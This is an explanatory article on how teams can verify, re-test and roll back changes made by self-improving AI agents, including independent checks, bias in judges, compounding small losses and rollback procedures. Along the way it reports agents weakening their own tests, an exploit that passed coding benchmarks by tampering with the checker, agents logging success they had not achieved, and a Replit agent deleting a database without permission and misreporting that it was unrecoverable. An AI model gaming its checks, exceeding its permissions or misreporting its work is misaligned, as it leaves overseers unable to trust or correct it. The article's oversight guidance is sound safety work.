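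Guo and colleagues used an outside comparison to decide whether to accept each new version. They ran it and the current version on a fixed set of hidden games. If the new version scored clearly lower, they rejected it and restored the old program and tests together. They told the agent only "accept" or "reject". In Breakout, this raised the average final score for each of the six models tested, for example from 7.4 to 15.2 for GPT-5.5. Simply forbidding agents to weaken their tests raised the average for only two of the six. Five of the six did worse when they could also see the hidden scores than when they saw only the verdict. Each average comes from only three runs with widely varying results, so the size of these differences is uncertain.

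Guo and colleagues also show why a stricter reading of the agent's own tests can't solve the problem. Suppose those tests pass for 98 percent of good changes and 93 percent of bad ones. A gate that accepts every change with a pass rejects 2 percent of the good changes and accepts 93 percent of the bad ones, so its two error rates add up to 95 percent. In general, the sum can't fall below

1 − (the largest difference in how often good and bad changes produce the same evidence)

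which here is 1 − 0.05, or 95 percent. A different rule can only exchange one kind of error for the other. To reduce both, the gate needs evidence that differs more between good and bad changes.

### What the author of a change does well

Involving the agent is still useful because it knows what it meant to change and why, which an outside check can't learn from error rates. The purchasing agent can state before the edit that it expects at most 10 lasting failures a day, and name the rule and the log entries to look at. Konstantinou and colleagues' result suggests asking for this information before the agent writes the new version.

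Some agents also recognise failures well when shown the evidence. Cao and colleagues gave Codex unlabelled recordings of its own Seaquest programs and asked which ones showed the program failing. Codex flagged 94 percent of the failing games, 9 percent of those with harmless changes and none of the unchanged ones. The open models were less reliable. On failing AppWorld days, three of them noticed that something had changed in 62, 50 and 10 percent of cases.

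The strongest argument for involving the agent that made the change is that it can repair failures. Cao and colleagues called the agents back after every failure without telling them what had changed. Where its program had raised no alarm, Codex repaired 69 of 77 failures in Seaquest, all 37 in autoscaling and all 55 in AppWorld. Two of the weaker open models repaired few of their failures in autoscaling, though they did better in AppWorld. In Seaquest, Codex's repairs were about as good after a bare alert as after a full report. A team can therefore keep the details of its check secret and still have the agent fix the problem.

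### Making the check independent

The delayed check should first measure the outcome. For the purchasing agent, that means comparing the orders the shop needed with the supplier's own list. An "order placed" entry in the agent's log is weaker evidence, because the agent can write it without placing the order. *Veritas* (Zhang, Bai and colleagues, 2026), a system that generates checks for agent tasks, applies the same principle. It gives the final state of a database priority over anything the agent wrote when that state can settle the question.

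Agents need this correction most where mistakes produce no error message. In the business software used for *Can Coding Agents Be General Agents?* (2026), a wrong field name caused an error at once, but a poor business decision caused none, and the agent almost always reported success. Checks on mechanisms still help locate the fault after an alarm. Practice supports using simple rules for the alarm itself. Google's *Monitoring Distributed Systems* advises against systems that try to learn their own thresholds and recommends simple rules that detect sudden changes in the rate of user requests.

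The changed system also shouldn't be able to modify the check or its data. Zhang and colleagues cite an exploit that scored 100 percent on three well-known tests of coding agents without solving any tasks. The official checks ran in a container that the agent could modify, and accepted the output as valid. The shop should run its check under an account that the purchasing agent can't use, with its own copy of the baseline and the limits. The agent may propose a better check but shouldn't install it. *Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement in the Era of Large Models* (2026) suggests running the old and new checks on the same stored versions and comparing both with a protected reference. If the new check passes a version that the reference rejects, the apparent improvement comes from an easier test.

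When checking a result takes judgement, someone other than the author should do it, but a new session of the same model offers little independence. Cao and colleagues asked for separate monitors after the Seaquest programs were finished. Monitors written by the original author missed 27 percent of the failures, and those written by a fresh session of the same model missed 33 percent. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that models from the same developer, or built on the same base, share more errors than other models do.

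Using a judge from another developer reduces the problem but doesn't remove it. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026) measured an average correlation of 0.21 between the errors of ten AI judges in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*. The correlation was stronger among the most accurate judges, even across companies, so agreement between judges can mislead. When Kaddour and colleagues asked three companies' models to predict the outcome of a task before any code existed, the models all gave the same answer in 87 percent of cases, and that answer was right only 13 percent of the time. Telling the judge to look for bugs made it less overconfident, but GPT-5.2-Codex lowered its estimates for good and bad solutions alike. The team running the system therefore still needs a small sample of human labels to correct the judge.

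### Testing the check with deliberate faults

A team can find out whether a check works by giving it something it ought to catch. Zhang and colleagues do this automatically by running each new check on a case known to be wrong, such as a task on which no work has been done. If the check passes it, the system generates a new one. The shop could connect a copy of the purchasing agent to a test supplier and try these versions:

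| Version under test | Correct result |
|---|---|
| Sends every order twice | Alarm |
| Sends no orders | Alarm or "not tested" |
| Logs success without contacting the supplier | Alarm |
| Works as before but words its log messages differently | Pass |

The second version repeats the fleeing divers' situation. The last one matters because a check that always raises an alarm would catch every fault.

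The test should confirm that the alarm reaches a person. Google's *Monitoring* points out that an alarm rule may not go off for months or years after it is written. It recommends testing separately that the measured figure changes, that the rule raises the alarm and that the message goes to the right place. To test the first two steps, the shop can give the check invented data for a day with 75 lasting failures, above the limit of 60. Increment's *Tests from the crypt* (2019) recommends deliberately causing failures in the running system, which also tests the parts that invented data bypasses. For automated purchasing, the shop should limit these failures to the test supplier.

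*Recoverability and Verifier Strength* (2026) proposes measuring a checker against a trusted reference before letting an agent improve itself unattended. It uses the Matthews correlation, which is 1 for perfect agreement and about 0 for a checker that does no better than chance. Suppose 5 of 100 test versions are faulty. A checker that passes everything is right 95 percent of the time, but by the usual convention its correlation is 0. A checker that catches 4 of the 5 faults and raises 3 false alarms is right only 96 percent of the time, but its correlation is 0.66.

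The choice of faults affects the result. In Seaquest, Codex's checks missed 39 percent of the failures under the nine changes that Cao and colleagues wrote, and 59 percent under the changes from the separate sessions. It is therefore better for someone who hasn't seen the check to write the faults. The number of faults also matters, because a check that catches all of 20 independently chosen faults could still miss up to 14 percent of faults of that kind, by the same calculation as for 20 cases without a failure.

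## Checking many changes that build on one another

A system can get worse even if every change passes its check. A change can repair one task and break another that the check didn't cover. Two changes can be harmless separately but cause a failure together, and small losses that the check permits can add up to a large one.

Suppose one agent changes the shop's price service to return prices in cents instead of dollars, and corrects every page that uses them. Another agent, working from the old code, adds a page of special offers that expects dollars. Both changes pass their tests, but once both are live, a $20 lamp costs $2,000 on the offers page. *AI Agent Pull Requests on GitHub* (2026) calls this a *semantic conflict*. Changes to the same lines usually stop a merge, and incompatible types can stop a build, but a program with a semantic conflict still compiles and runs.

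*Passes Alone, Fails Together* (2026) looks for such faults by merging patches that coding agents wrote independently and running hidden tests on the result. A delayed check also tests changes in combination, but only those that are live when it runs. If the price service's check runs at 16:00 and the offers page goes live at 17:00, that check will pass. The offers page needs its own check that compares the displayed prices with the database.

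### Thirty losses of 1 percent

Suppose the shop accepts any change that lowers its support assistant's success rate by no more than 1 percent of the previous value. If thirty changes in a row each lose 1 percent, the assistant keeps 0.99^30, or about 74 percent, of its original success rate. Every change passes because each is compared with the version just before it, which already includes the earlier losses.

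Thirty losses in a row are the worst case. If each change were as likely to gain 1 percent as to lose it, performance would stay about the same. But an agent picks changes for their effect on one target, and everything else only has to stay within the limit, so losses outside the target can easily outnumber gains.

A 1 percent limit is also very hard to enforce on a single change. If the assistant starts at a success rate of 70 percent, a 1 percent loss lowers it to 69.3 percent. By the formula for comparing two success rates, detecting that drop takes about 68,000 tasks per version. After thirty such losses the rate is 52 percent, and about 110 tasks per version are enough to detect the difference from the original.

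The same problem arises in medical trials that test whether a new drug is no worse than an existing one by more than a set margin. Beryl and Vach (2011), in *Is there a danger of “biocreep” with non-inferiority trials?*, describe how a slightly inferior treatment can become the standard for the next trial, so that treatments get worse over time. *Non-adherence in non-inferiority trials* illustrates this with four successive treatments that are 10, 20, 30 and 40 percent less effective than the original. *A victim of its own progress* recommends basing the margin at least partly on the trials that first compared the older drug with a placebo.

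Coding agents that build on their own work may decline in a similar way. *SlopCodeBench* (2026) cites an experiment by Deng and colleagues in which agents' pass rates fell from 80 to 38 percent across 98 linked milestones. Later milestones may have been harder, which could explain the drop. *Do Modifications Made by Coding Agents Make Subsequent Software Maintenance Harder?* (2026) addresses this possibility by also starting agents from code that developers wrote, and concludes that tests starting from developers' code overstate what agents can sustain on their own.

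### A harness that tests each new rule

Tayebati and colleagues built their harness to decide which of an agent's self-written rules to keep. After each turn, an evaluation service scores the agent's work from 0 to 1 on measures such as task completion. A low score early in a long task may only mean that the agent hasn't finished, so the harness tracks the scores over time. It flags a session if ten turns pass without real progress while the best score is still below 0.5, or if a score drops more than 0.15 below its best. It then scores the latest turn's tool calls. If one of these scores or a direct measure of the outcome is also too low, the harness stores the session as a case for later tests.

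The harness then leaves a notice for the agent, which can inspect the failure and write a rule to prevent it. In the paper's example, an agent that keeps changing the wrong file writes the rule "verify the target path before any destructive action". The rule applies provisionally while the harness tests it.

Where possible, the harness uses replay. It reruns up to three stored failures of the kind the rule is meant to prevent, and up to two *protected cases*, which are stored sessions with some scores that were good. It keeps the rule if both of these conditions hold:

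- the target score rises by at least 0.05 in at least one of the failure cases
- no score falls by 0.05 or more in any of the replayed cases.

A large improvement can't make up for damage elsewhere. If the replay is inconclusive, the harness tries again, up to three times in all.

In replay, 420 rules passed and 383 failed and were rejected. Of the rejected rules, 172 had not improved their target. The other 211 (55 percent) had fixed their target but damaged something that had worked, in one case lowering a task-completion score by 0.60. A team that checked only the original failure would have kept those 211 rules, which were about a third of the 631 that fixed their target.

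Some of that damage may have been due to chance. Agents don't behave identically each time, and replaying five sessions with four scores each gives 20 comparisons, so the harness could reject many harmless rules by chance, just as testing 20 metrics after a deployment causes many false alarms. Tayebati and colleagues did not measure how often a second replay would give the same verdict. The replays can also miss harm, because two protected cases are few and the harness doesn't choose them for their relevance to the rule. These cases also come only from sessions in which something else went wrong, because the harness doesn't store sessions that went well. The true share of harmful rules could be higher or lower than the replays suggest.

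### Forward trials

When the harness can't replay old cases, it uses a forward trial, which resembles a delayed check. The agent works with the new rule for three more sessions, and the harness counts how many show the original failure. It keeps the rule if the failure stops or its rate drops by at least 0.05.

| | Replay | Forward trial |
|---|---|---|
| Evidence | Up to five stored sessions | The next three sessions |
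| Comparison | The same sessions before and after the rule | Different sessions before and after the rule |
| Damage to other work | Visible in the replayed cases | Not measured |
| Main obstacle | The old environment may be impossible to restore | Three sessions may not include the failure |

With only three sessions to check, the harness will often keep a rule that has no effect. If a failure occurs in 30 percent of sessions, all three will be free of it 34 percent of the time (0.7³), and the harness will keep the rule. If there is no earlier record, the harness treats the earlier failure rate as 100 percent and rejects the rule only if the failure occurs in all three sessions. The useless rule then has a 97 percent chance of being kept (1 − 0.3³).

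Terminal-Bench, a set of command-line tasks, allowed only forward trials because a replay would have required rebuilding the whole environment. All 70 rules that agents proposed there passed. Across the study, agents proposed 2,306 rules and the harness kept 1,244. Replay settled only 803 of the proposals, and about two thirds of the kept rules had passed nothing stricter than a forward trial.

A delayed check can count every kind of failure in the same live sessions, and so detect whether the new rule causes a different one. It can also wait for more sessions. If it requires nine in a row without the original failure, the useless rule will pass only 4 percent of the time. Replay is still worth running first when possible, since it can reject a harmful rule before many users encounter it.

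Replays can fail silently too. In a set of simulated conversations with airline customers, the harness set its replay limit in agent turns, but the benchmark counted messages. Many replays therefore stopped before reaching the behaviour under test. Before trusting a result, the team should confirm that the replay got as far as the original failure.

### Did the agents do better?

Tayebati and colleagues compared agents with and without the harness in 16 pairs of runs, using four models on AppWorld's simulated apps, command-line tasks, and simulated airline and retail customers. With the harness, the average task score was higher in all 16 pairs, and the number of tasks completed in all four attempts was higher in 12 pairs and equal in the other four.

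The gains were mostly small, and only two of the 16 95-percent confidence intervals exclude zero. One is for GPT-5.6 Terra on AppWorld, whose score rose from 0.701 to 0.723 (interval for the gain, 0.006 to 0.040). The other is for Claude Sonnet 5 with retail customers, whose score rose from 0.669 to 0.701 (0.003 to 0.061). But all 16 pairs showed a gain, which would be very unlikely if the harness did nothing, though the pairs share tasks and so aren't fully independent.

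The results also don't show how much the tests of new rules contributed, because Tayebati and colleagues did not run a third group of agents that kept every rule immediately. They used a single random seed and assumed that the agent would not try to get around the harness. Model costs rose to 1.72 times those of the plain agent, and runs took 1.7 to 7 times as long, mainly because the agent waited for its scores after each turn.

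### Rules that pass alone and do harm together

To guard against rules that interfere with one another, the harness also reruns its stored cases with all active rules in force. The whole set fails if any score in any case has dropped by 0.05 or more.

This re-test missed a decline in one of the runs. On AppWorld, GPT-5.6 Luna with the harness scored slightly higher than the same model without it in the first quarter of the tasks, by 0.017 points on average, but 0.016 points lower in the last quarter. Meanwhile, its average number of active rules grew from 13 to 70, and every rule had passed its own test.

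Tayebati and colleagues give three reasons why the re-test could not have caught the decline. The re-test covered only stored failures, but the decline affected ordinary tasks. Its limit of 0.05 applied to each case, but the decline was smaller than that and spread over many tasks. Finally, if the agent had trouble finding the right rule among 70, rerunning an old case might not have recreated that difficulty.

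Luna's decline may be due to chance. The paper gives results by quarter for only five of the 16 runs, and three of those five improved over time. Luna's trend has a p-value of 0.02, but among five independent runs with no real trend, at least one would look this extreme about 10 percent of the time. GPT-5.6 Terra accumulated 47 rules on the same tasks and kept its advantage throughout.

Research on agent *skills*, which are stored instructions for particular kinds of task, makes such a decline plausible. In *EconSkills* (2026), a web agent completed 28.1 percent of its tasks with no skills, 11.4 percent with all 50 skills in its context, and 28.3 percent with five skills selected for each task. An agent that looks up its own instructions can also pick the wrong ones. *Dynamic Agent Skills* (2026) reports an experiment in which agents chose the right skill 96 to 98 percent of the time from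 collections of 16 to 32, but 64 percent of the time from a collection of 256.

The effect does not always grow with the collection. In *Skill-Use* (2026), most of the loss came between one skill and ten, with little further change up to 30. The agents used no skill more often than they used the wrong one. The content of the skills also matters. *One Skill Too Many* (2026) found that adding a skill similar to an existing one reduced the use of the existing skill by 14 percentage points more than adding an unrelated skill did. Task completion stayed flat, so a check that measured only completion would have missed the change.

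A re-test of accumulated rules should include recent ordinary tasks as well as old failures. The agent should look up its rules as it does in live use. The team should examine the result of each task and the average over all tasks, and record how many rules are active and how often the agent uses each one.

### A fixed reference

Lonkar (2026), in *Evidence-Governed Adoption of Self-Generated Updates in Autonomous AI Agents*, proposes comparing a change with two baselines. The ability that the change is meant to improve must be better than in the current version. The abilities it must not damage may fall below their level in a fixed older version, the *reference*, only by a set tolerance.

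Suppose the reference version of the support assistant resolves 70 percent of questions, and the tolerance is 3 percentage points. The shop then rejects any change that takes the assistant below 67 percent, whether it is the first change or the thirtieth. With a moving baseline, each accepted version that performed slightly worse would lower the limit for the next one.

A reference can't last forever, because the shop will add products and the assistant will need new abilities. But if the shop simply declared the current version to be the new reference, it would forget any loss up to that point. Lonkar therefore requires a *bridge test*, which compares the new reference with the old one and has its own tolerance. The largest permitted loss since the original reference is

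current tolerance + the tolerances of all the bridge tests so far

If the shop replaces its reference twice and allows a loss of 1 point each time, the assistant can be at most 3 + 1 + 1 = 5 points worse than the original, however many changes it has accepted. A moving baseline replaces the reference after every change, so the permitted loss keeps growing.

The limit holds at a confidence level the team chooses, such as 95 percent for the whole series of tests. It covers only the abilities the tests measure, and all the tests must use the same kinds of task. If the questions get harder from one bridge test to the next, the tolerances no longer add up in this way.

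### An evaluator that favours the new version

A fixed reference doesn't help if the evaluator is biased towards new versions. For example, if a change makes the assistant wordier, a judge that favors long answers will tend to score the new version higher.

Like Zhou and colleagues, Lonkar corrects for this bias with a second sample of tasks, scored by both the everyday evaluator and a more trusted method, such as human graders or an automatic test of the outcome. The rule subtracts a cautious estimate of the bias before each decision. Each change needs its own sample, because each may affect the evaluator differently.

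Lonkar tested the correction in 3,000 simulated campaigns, each with ten proposed changes. Each change was equally likely to be good or harmful. Good changes raised the true score by 0.25, and harmful ones lowered it by 0.10. The rule was meant to accept only gains of at least 0.05, but with an evaluator bias of 0.25, a harmful change appeared to raise the score by 0.15. Without the correction, the rule adopted at least one harmful change in 2,997 of the 3,000 campaigns. The other three may well have had no harmful changes to adopt, because all ten changes are good in about one campaign in 1,024. With the correction, the rule adopted no harmful changes.

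With a bias of 0.10, harmful changes seemed to have no effect, and the uncorrected rule rejected them too. The correction therefore matters only if the bias is large enough to lift a harmful change over the limit, but a team can't know whether it is without measuring the bias.

The correction also rejects good changes when the samples are too small. With 5,000 observations in each sample, the corrected rule accepted between 53 and 76 percent of the good changes, depending on the bias, while the uncorrected rule accepted them all. With 20,000 observations, the corrected rule did too. Smaller improvements need more data. Lonkar's cautious formula requires 84,564 observations per measure to be reasonably sure of accepting a first change that beats the required gain by 0.10, and 231,929 for the hundredth such change. The shop's purchasing agent, with 2,000 requests a day, would need six weeks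 to collect enough for the first change. The trusted method would also have to score four fifths of the observations, which is hardly possible if it relies on human graders.

The second sample must also resemble the tasks in the main test. When Lonkar deliberately used a sample with a bias of 0.05 while the real bias was 0.25, the corrected rule adopted harmful changes in all 3,000 campaigns.

Lonkar did not test the method on a real agent. The simulation also had no gradual decline or change of reference, so only the mathematics supports the fixed reference and the bridge tests. For a small team, comparing versions with a fixed reference is the more useful part of the proposal. The team can apply the correction to a smaller sample of human labels if it accepts weaker guarantees.

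### A procedure for a series of changes

The shop should still check each change against the version before it. It can replay the failure that the change is meant to fix and a few tasks the change might damage, then run a delayed check on live results. The shop should also re-test the whole system on a schedule, with every accepted change in place, and compare it with both the last re-tested version and a fixed older one.

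The table shows why both comparisons are necessary. In this example, the shop raises an alarm if the assistant's success rate is at least 3 points lower than in either version. The figures don't include chance variation.

| Re-test | Success rate | Compared with last re-test | Compared with January | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| January | 70% | – | – | Becomes the fixed reference |
| February | 68% | −2 | −2 | Pass |
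| March | 66% | −2 | −4 | Alarm: slow decline |
| April, after repairs | 75% | +9 | +5 | Pass |
| May | 71% | −4 | +1 | Alarm: sudden loss |

Comparing March's results only with February's would have missed the slow decline, and comparing May's only with January's would have missed the loss of almost half of April's gain. Comparing with the last re-test also narrows the search for the cause to the changes made since then.

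How often to re-test depends on how much the system could lose between tests. If each change may cause a loss of up to 1 percent and the shop can accept a total loss of 5 percent, it should re-test after every fifth change. An agent that makes 20 changes a day would then need four re-tests a day, so a slower pace or a stricter limit on the loss from each change may be cheaper. Some changes need an immediate re-test. *Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement in the Era of Large Models* suggests recording what each check relies on, so that a later edit to any of these triggers the check again. For example, if the offers page's check is recorded as relying on prices in dollars, a change to the price format should trigger that check.

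The shop should keep the old version working, as well as its old scores, so that it can run both versions on the same questions and rule out a change in difficulty. For rules stored outside the model, an even simpler reference is the same agent with all its self-written rules switched off. If the agent without rules does as well as the agent with 70, the rules aren't worth keeping.

Each re-test should include some new questions, because reusing the same ones lets useless changes through. In *Which Self-Improvements Should We Trust?*, Sun, Zeng and colleagues (2026) had a language model propose changes to a program that classifies forest land, and scored the proposals on the same 2,000 examples for 200 rounds. A rule that kept the best-scoring proposal whenever it beat the current version accepted about 390 changes in 30 runs, 75 of which brought no improvement on separate data. Their method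 tells the model only which proposal was accepted, if any, and requires stronger evidence as the rounds go on. It accepted about 96 changes, all of them real improvements.

Both methods ended with almost the same total gain, 7.04 and 7.02 percentage points, so the useless changes did little lasting harm in that experiment. They can do more harm in other systems. In ZayxShawn's experiments with agents that rewrote their own prompts, the weakest agent lost 4.9 points when it kept every change that seemed to help.

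When the reference becomes outdated, the shop should run a bridge test while both versions still work, and add the permitted loss to a running total. This is urgent if the language model's supplier announces that it will withdraw the model. After the withdrawal, the old version can't run, so the shop can no longer measure how much the assistant has lost since January.

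## What to do when the check fails

At 22:00, the price service's delayed check finds 40 of 200 prices out of date. Until someone acts, the shop will keep selling about 100 items an hour at the wrong price. The shop should first confirm the alarm and limit the harm, then roll back to the old version or release a fix, and after that find the cause and check again. Finding the cause can usually wait, because a rollback can stop the harm before anyone knows which line of code is wrong.

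### Confirming the alarm and limiting the harm

Some alarms take only a minute to confirm. A script can look up the 40 prices again on the live page and in the database, and verify that the check examined the right version.

Alarms based on a statistical test take longer to confirm, because the team must repeat the test on new data. In the earlier example of 1,000 deployments, waiting for a second failed four-hour test would cut false alarms from about 33 to one and correct alarms from 19 to 17.

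While it waits, the shop can take steps that are easy to reverse. It can stop new deployments and block its agents from editing their own rules, so that the system doesn't change during the investigation. AWS's pipelines also block new deployments while a severe alarm is active, but a developer can override the block to release a fix.

An agent that acts on outside systems needs tighter limits. Lonkar suggests limiting which tools a new version on trial can use and how many tool calls it can make, or requiring approval for its actions. The same limits suit an agent suspected of a regression. The purchasing agent could keep preparing orders while a person approves each one, since stopping it altogether might leave the shop without stock.

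For the price service, restarting the servers one at a time would clear the stored prices. All prices would then be correct until the next update at 18:00 the following day, which would give the shop 20 hours to prepare a proper repair.

### Rollback or a new fix

Rollback is usually the better choice because the old version has already worked in real use. At AWS, an automatic rollback has often started before the engineer on duty begins to respond. It reverses all the team's ongoing deployments in the affected region, so nobody has to work out first which one caused the problem.

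Hours of delay make a rollback harder. If the shop's agents have deployed 15 more changes since 10:00, restoring the version from 09:59 removes those as well. Removing only the faulty change keeps the other 15, but the resulting code has never run before and needs the same tests as any new version. It may not run at all if a later change uses a function that the faulty one introduced.

The new version may also have written data that the old one would misread after a rollback. Suppose it began saving order prices in cents in a field that used to hold dollars, and had saved 6,000 orders this way by 22:00. The price of a $20 lamp would be stored as 2000, which the old code would read as $2,000 and could refund in full.

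A *reversible migration*, a change of data format with a tested way to undo it, prevents this. The new version writes cents into a new field and keeps filling in the old one until the delayed check has passed. AWS looks for such problems before production by running old and new code side by side, typically for 30 minutes or an hour. Its sample checklist for reviewers also includes whether a change can be rolled back without issues.

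A new fix makes more sense than rolling back if the old version can't read the current data, has a security hole or depends on a language model that its provider has withdrawn. It may also be better if conditions have changed since the update. Suppose the supplier replaces its ordering system on Tuesday afternoon, and the purchasing agent's new retry rule works better with the replacement than the old rule would. Rolling back would then cause more orders to fail. Trying the old rule on a few current requests to a test supplier would show this before the rollback.

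If the faulty part has a feature flag, switching it off is often better than either option, because everything else stays as it is.

### Undoing an agent's change to itself

An agent that edits its own harness can't assume it can undo the edit. *EvoUndo* (Sah, Jain and colleagues, 2026) gave a language model 600 tasks that required it to change part of an agent's harness, such as its settings or tools, and to write a program to undo each change. To pass the undo test, the program had to restore the earlier state in at least 19 of 20 simulated cases in each of two sets. Of the 478 changes that did what the task required, 197 (41 percent) failed this test.

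If a change raises a time limit from 30 to 60 seconds, the settings afterwards contain only the number 60, so the undo program needs a copy of the old value. If the setting did not exist before the change, the program has to delete it instead. Undoing a change that inserts a step into a sequence also requires a record of the original order.

Most of the failures happened because the model lacked suitable undo commands. It had commands for restoring settings, prompts, tools and request routing, but a reference program using the same commands could undo only 48 of the 197 changes. After Sah and colleagues added more commands, including ones for files, network connections and ordered sequences, the reference program could undo 191. There were no undo failures in the group of tasks that changed only settings.

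These results come from a simulated harness, and each test undid the change immediately. They don't show how well the undo programs would work after hours of further edits, which could overwrite the same settings. But they support saving the old values before an edit and testing the undo program before the edit goes live. In IT Brew's *How reversible is an agentic mistake?*, Avinash Rajeev of the consultancy PwC recommends leaving critical tasks to a fixed script, which can write an "undo file" containing the original state.

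### What rollback leaves behind

| What the faulty version affected | After a rollback | What else helps |
|---|---|---|
| Code, settings, prompts and rules | Restored, if someone saved the old ones | Copies outside the agent's workspace |
| Records in a new format | Still in the new format | Reversible migration |
| The agent's memories | Still there, unless the rollback covers them | Snapshot, or deletion of memories stored since the change |
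| Deleted data | Still missing | Snapshot or backup |
| Messages to customers | Already sent | Correction |
| Payments and orders | Still in force | Refund, cancellation or return |

A team should test for itself what it can restore rather than rely on an agent's answer. In July 2025, an agent from the software company Replit deleted a customer's database without permission. According to IT Brew, the agent wrongly told the customer that nobody could restore it, but checkpoints, which are copies of a system's data at one moment, made it possible to reverse the deletion.

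Restoring a whole snapshot can do new damage. If the shop restored its order database to the 09:59 state, it would lose the 6,000 orders placed since then. It is safer to open the snapshot separately and copy back only the records that the faulty version damaged.

Actions outside the shop need a *compensating action*, a new action that makes up for the first. The shop can refund customers who paid too much for the 400 items it sold at the wrong price, but it may have to accept the loss on those who paid too little. It can cancel duplicate orders or return the goods and pay for shipping. It needs a log of every outside action and the system version running at the time. Each refund should include the order number so that retrying it doesn't pay the customer twice.

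Lonkar advises identifying irreversible actions before a new version can take them. For example, the shop could hold large payments to suppliers until the new version passes the six-hour check.

Restoring an agent's memory can also cause it to repeat actions. If the purchasing agent returns to its state at 10:00, it has no record of the orders it placed at noon and may place them again. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of agents with lasting memory, warns that an agent tends to word its requests slightly differently after a restore, so the outside system treats them as new. The survey's remedy is to record irreversible actions and give the restored agent the recorded results instead of letting it resend the requests. Only 27 of the 435 works the survey covers offer any way to roll back.

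### Rollback in two simulated robot systems

There is little evidence on how well rollback works for systems that keep changing themselves, and two of the more detailed studies concern robots. *Evolving Skill Modules under a Fixed Planner* (Qin, Luan and colleagues, 2026) used a simulated two-armed robot, which had to put a peg into a hole. Four learned programs took turns controlling the robot and were trained further over 13 iterations. In three iterations, the researchers made the new version worse by adding random noise to its parameters. They ran the experiment with four random seeds, for a total of twelve regressions.

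When no gate tested new versions before release, a regression lowered the reward (the score for how well the robot did its task) by 14.5% ± 8.1% on average. The reward recovered after about one more training iteration in eleven of the twelve cases, but did not recover during the observed period in the other case.

Another group of runs rolled back automatically whenever the reward fell more than 15 percent below its recent median. This rule caught all three regressions in three of the runs and none in the fourth, with no false alarms. Recovery took about 0.9 iterations, the same as without rollback, possibly because the learning program in every group already discarded retrained parts that scored worse than before.

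A gate that tested each version before release blocked all twelve regressions. This was almost certain, because Qin and colleagues chose noise strong enough to exceed the gate's limit. The gate also rejected 22.5 percent of the versions without added noise, though some of these may have been worse than their predecessors.

The size of the loss and the speed of recovery don't carry over to software agents. A robot's control program can recover through further training, but a wrong line of code stays wrong until somebody changes it. The simulated regressions also left no wrong orders behind. A fixed limit has the same weakness in any system, because a 12 percent loss doesn't trigger a 15 percent rule.

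The other study, *Governed Capability Evolution* (Qin, Luan and colleagues, 2026), tested rollback on a simulated robot arm that grasped, aligned and placed objects. The experiment activated upgraded skills, then introduced sensor noise, delayed movements, unfamiliar object positions, or all three together. With 48 rollbacks for each of five random seeds, 79.6% ± 6.2% of attempts succeeded. A rollback counted as successful if the robot returned to a safe, working state, even if it didn't regain its earlier performance.

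Before activating each new version, the system checked that the version still supported recovery. Without this check, the success rate would have been 58.3 percent, according to a calculation from the recorded runs rather than a new experiment.

These rates don't predict how often a software rollback will work. Restoring a prompt's previous text almost always succeeds, but the agent may still perform badly if its tools or users have changed. The robot may have had the same problem, since restoring an old skill does not remove sensor noise. The practice of testing recovery before release does apply to software agents, and *EvoUndo*'s failures also suggest this.

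### When rollback can be automatic

A delayed check can start a rollback without asking anyone if all of these conditions hold:

- a second measurement confirms a large loss
- the old version has passed its own delayed check and still suits current conditions
- the old version can read everything the new one has written
- no later change depends on the faulty one
- the rollback won't repeat payments, orders or messages
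- the system has not already reversed the same change.

The original price service meets these conditions if no later change depends on it, since it only reads prices. The version that saves orders in cents doesn't meet them, so a person should choose between rollback and a new fix while the system automatically limits the harm.

A person should also make the decision when the results conflict. If the new retry rule prevents most lasting failures but raises task time above the recorded limit, whether to give up the improvement is a business decision.

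A delayed check that may need a human decision should run during working hours if the fault's trigger allows it.

### Finding the faulty change by halving

Suppose a scheduled re-test fails after 32 changes, and the version before them still passes. The team can use *bisection* to find the faulty change. They build a version with only the first 16 changes and rerun the test on it. If the test fails, the fault is among those 16; otherwise, it is among the later 16. Halving the remaining group each time leaves 8, 4, 2 and finally 1 change, so finding the fault among 32 changes takes five tests.

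Testing an obvious likely cause first is often worthwhile. If one change has a 50% chance of being the cause, testing it alone, then repeatedly halving the other 31 only if necessary, takes at most 3.5 tests on average.

The price fault appears only after a price update, so waiting for the evening update at every step would take five days. On a test copy, the team can update prices at any time and finish in minutes. The team should therefore save the faulty version, its logs and a copy of the data before rolling back.

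The test must also be reliable, because one wrong result sends the search to the wrong half. If each test is right 90 percent of the time, all five will be right only 59 percent of the time (0.9⁵). Running each test three times and taking the majority result raises this to 87 percent but requires 15 runs. Tracing a small loss of quality, such as a drop in success rate from 70 to 67 percent, would take about 19,000 tasks over the five steps, plus those for the original version. In that case, examining a few likely changes may be the only practical option.

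Halving also assumes that a single change is at fault. When the shop's offers page showed a $20 lamp at $2,000, two changes together had caused the error. The earlier one switched the price service to cents, and the later one was the offers page. Halving the history would point to the offers page, because the failure first appeared with it, but the team might still prefer to fix the earlier change.

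A team can test an agent's stored rules in a similar way, by switching some of them off. Suppose two of 32 rules cause harm only when both are on, and each half of the set contains one of them. Each half then passes when tested alone. The team can keep the first half on while it searches the second, which takes four tests. It then keeps the rule it found on and searches the first half, which takes four more. With the two tests of the separate halves, the total is ten.

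### Checking the repair

The second check should repeat the measurements that failed, after the original trigger has occurred again. At 22:30, all prices would match the database whether the system had been restarted, rolled back or correctly fixed. A restart leaves the fault in place, and only a check after the next evening's update can distinguish it from a lasting repair.

The second check should also draw another 200 products at random, because an agent that sees the list of 40 wrong prices could correct only those 40 and pass the same check. Wei, Guan and colleagues (2026) point out in *Self-Evolving Agent Harness* that edits based on a set of test results need to be tested on fresh data. The second check should also confirm that the shop has dealt with each wrong order exactly once.

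### When automatic repair does harm

Automatic rollback after a false alarm can remove a good change. *Beyond Endpoint Performance* (2026) measured a similar tradeoff in agents that update their own stored instructions. Safeguards reduced harmful updates from 12.4 to 6.2 percent but raised missed improvements from 0 to 16.5 percent. Those safeguards acted before updates were adopted, whereas rollback acts afterward. After removing a change, the team should record whether it found a fault in the change and, if it found none, test the change again.

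Automatic repair can also start a loop. Suppose the purchasing agent's new retry rule takes effect at 10:00, and the six-hour check finds duplicate orders and restores the old rule at 16:00. The next morning, the agent examines the failures under the old rule and writes the same new rule again. If this repeats daily, the faulty rule is in force a quarter of the time, even though every check catches it. Memories stored under the new rule, such as a note that four retries worked well, could make this more likely.

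To break the loop, the system can store the rejected rule and the reason it was rejected where the agent reads them before each edit. But the agent may write a slightly different rule with the same fault, so the system should also count reversals. After the second reversal in the same part of the program, it should block further edits there and call a person.

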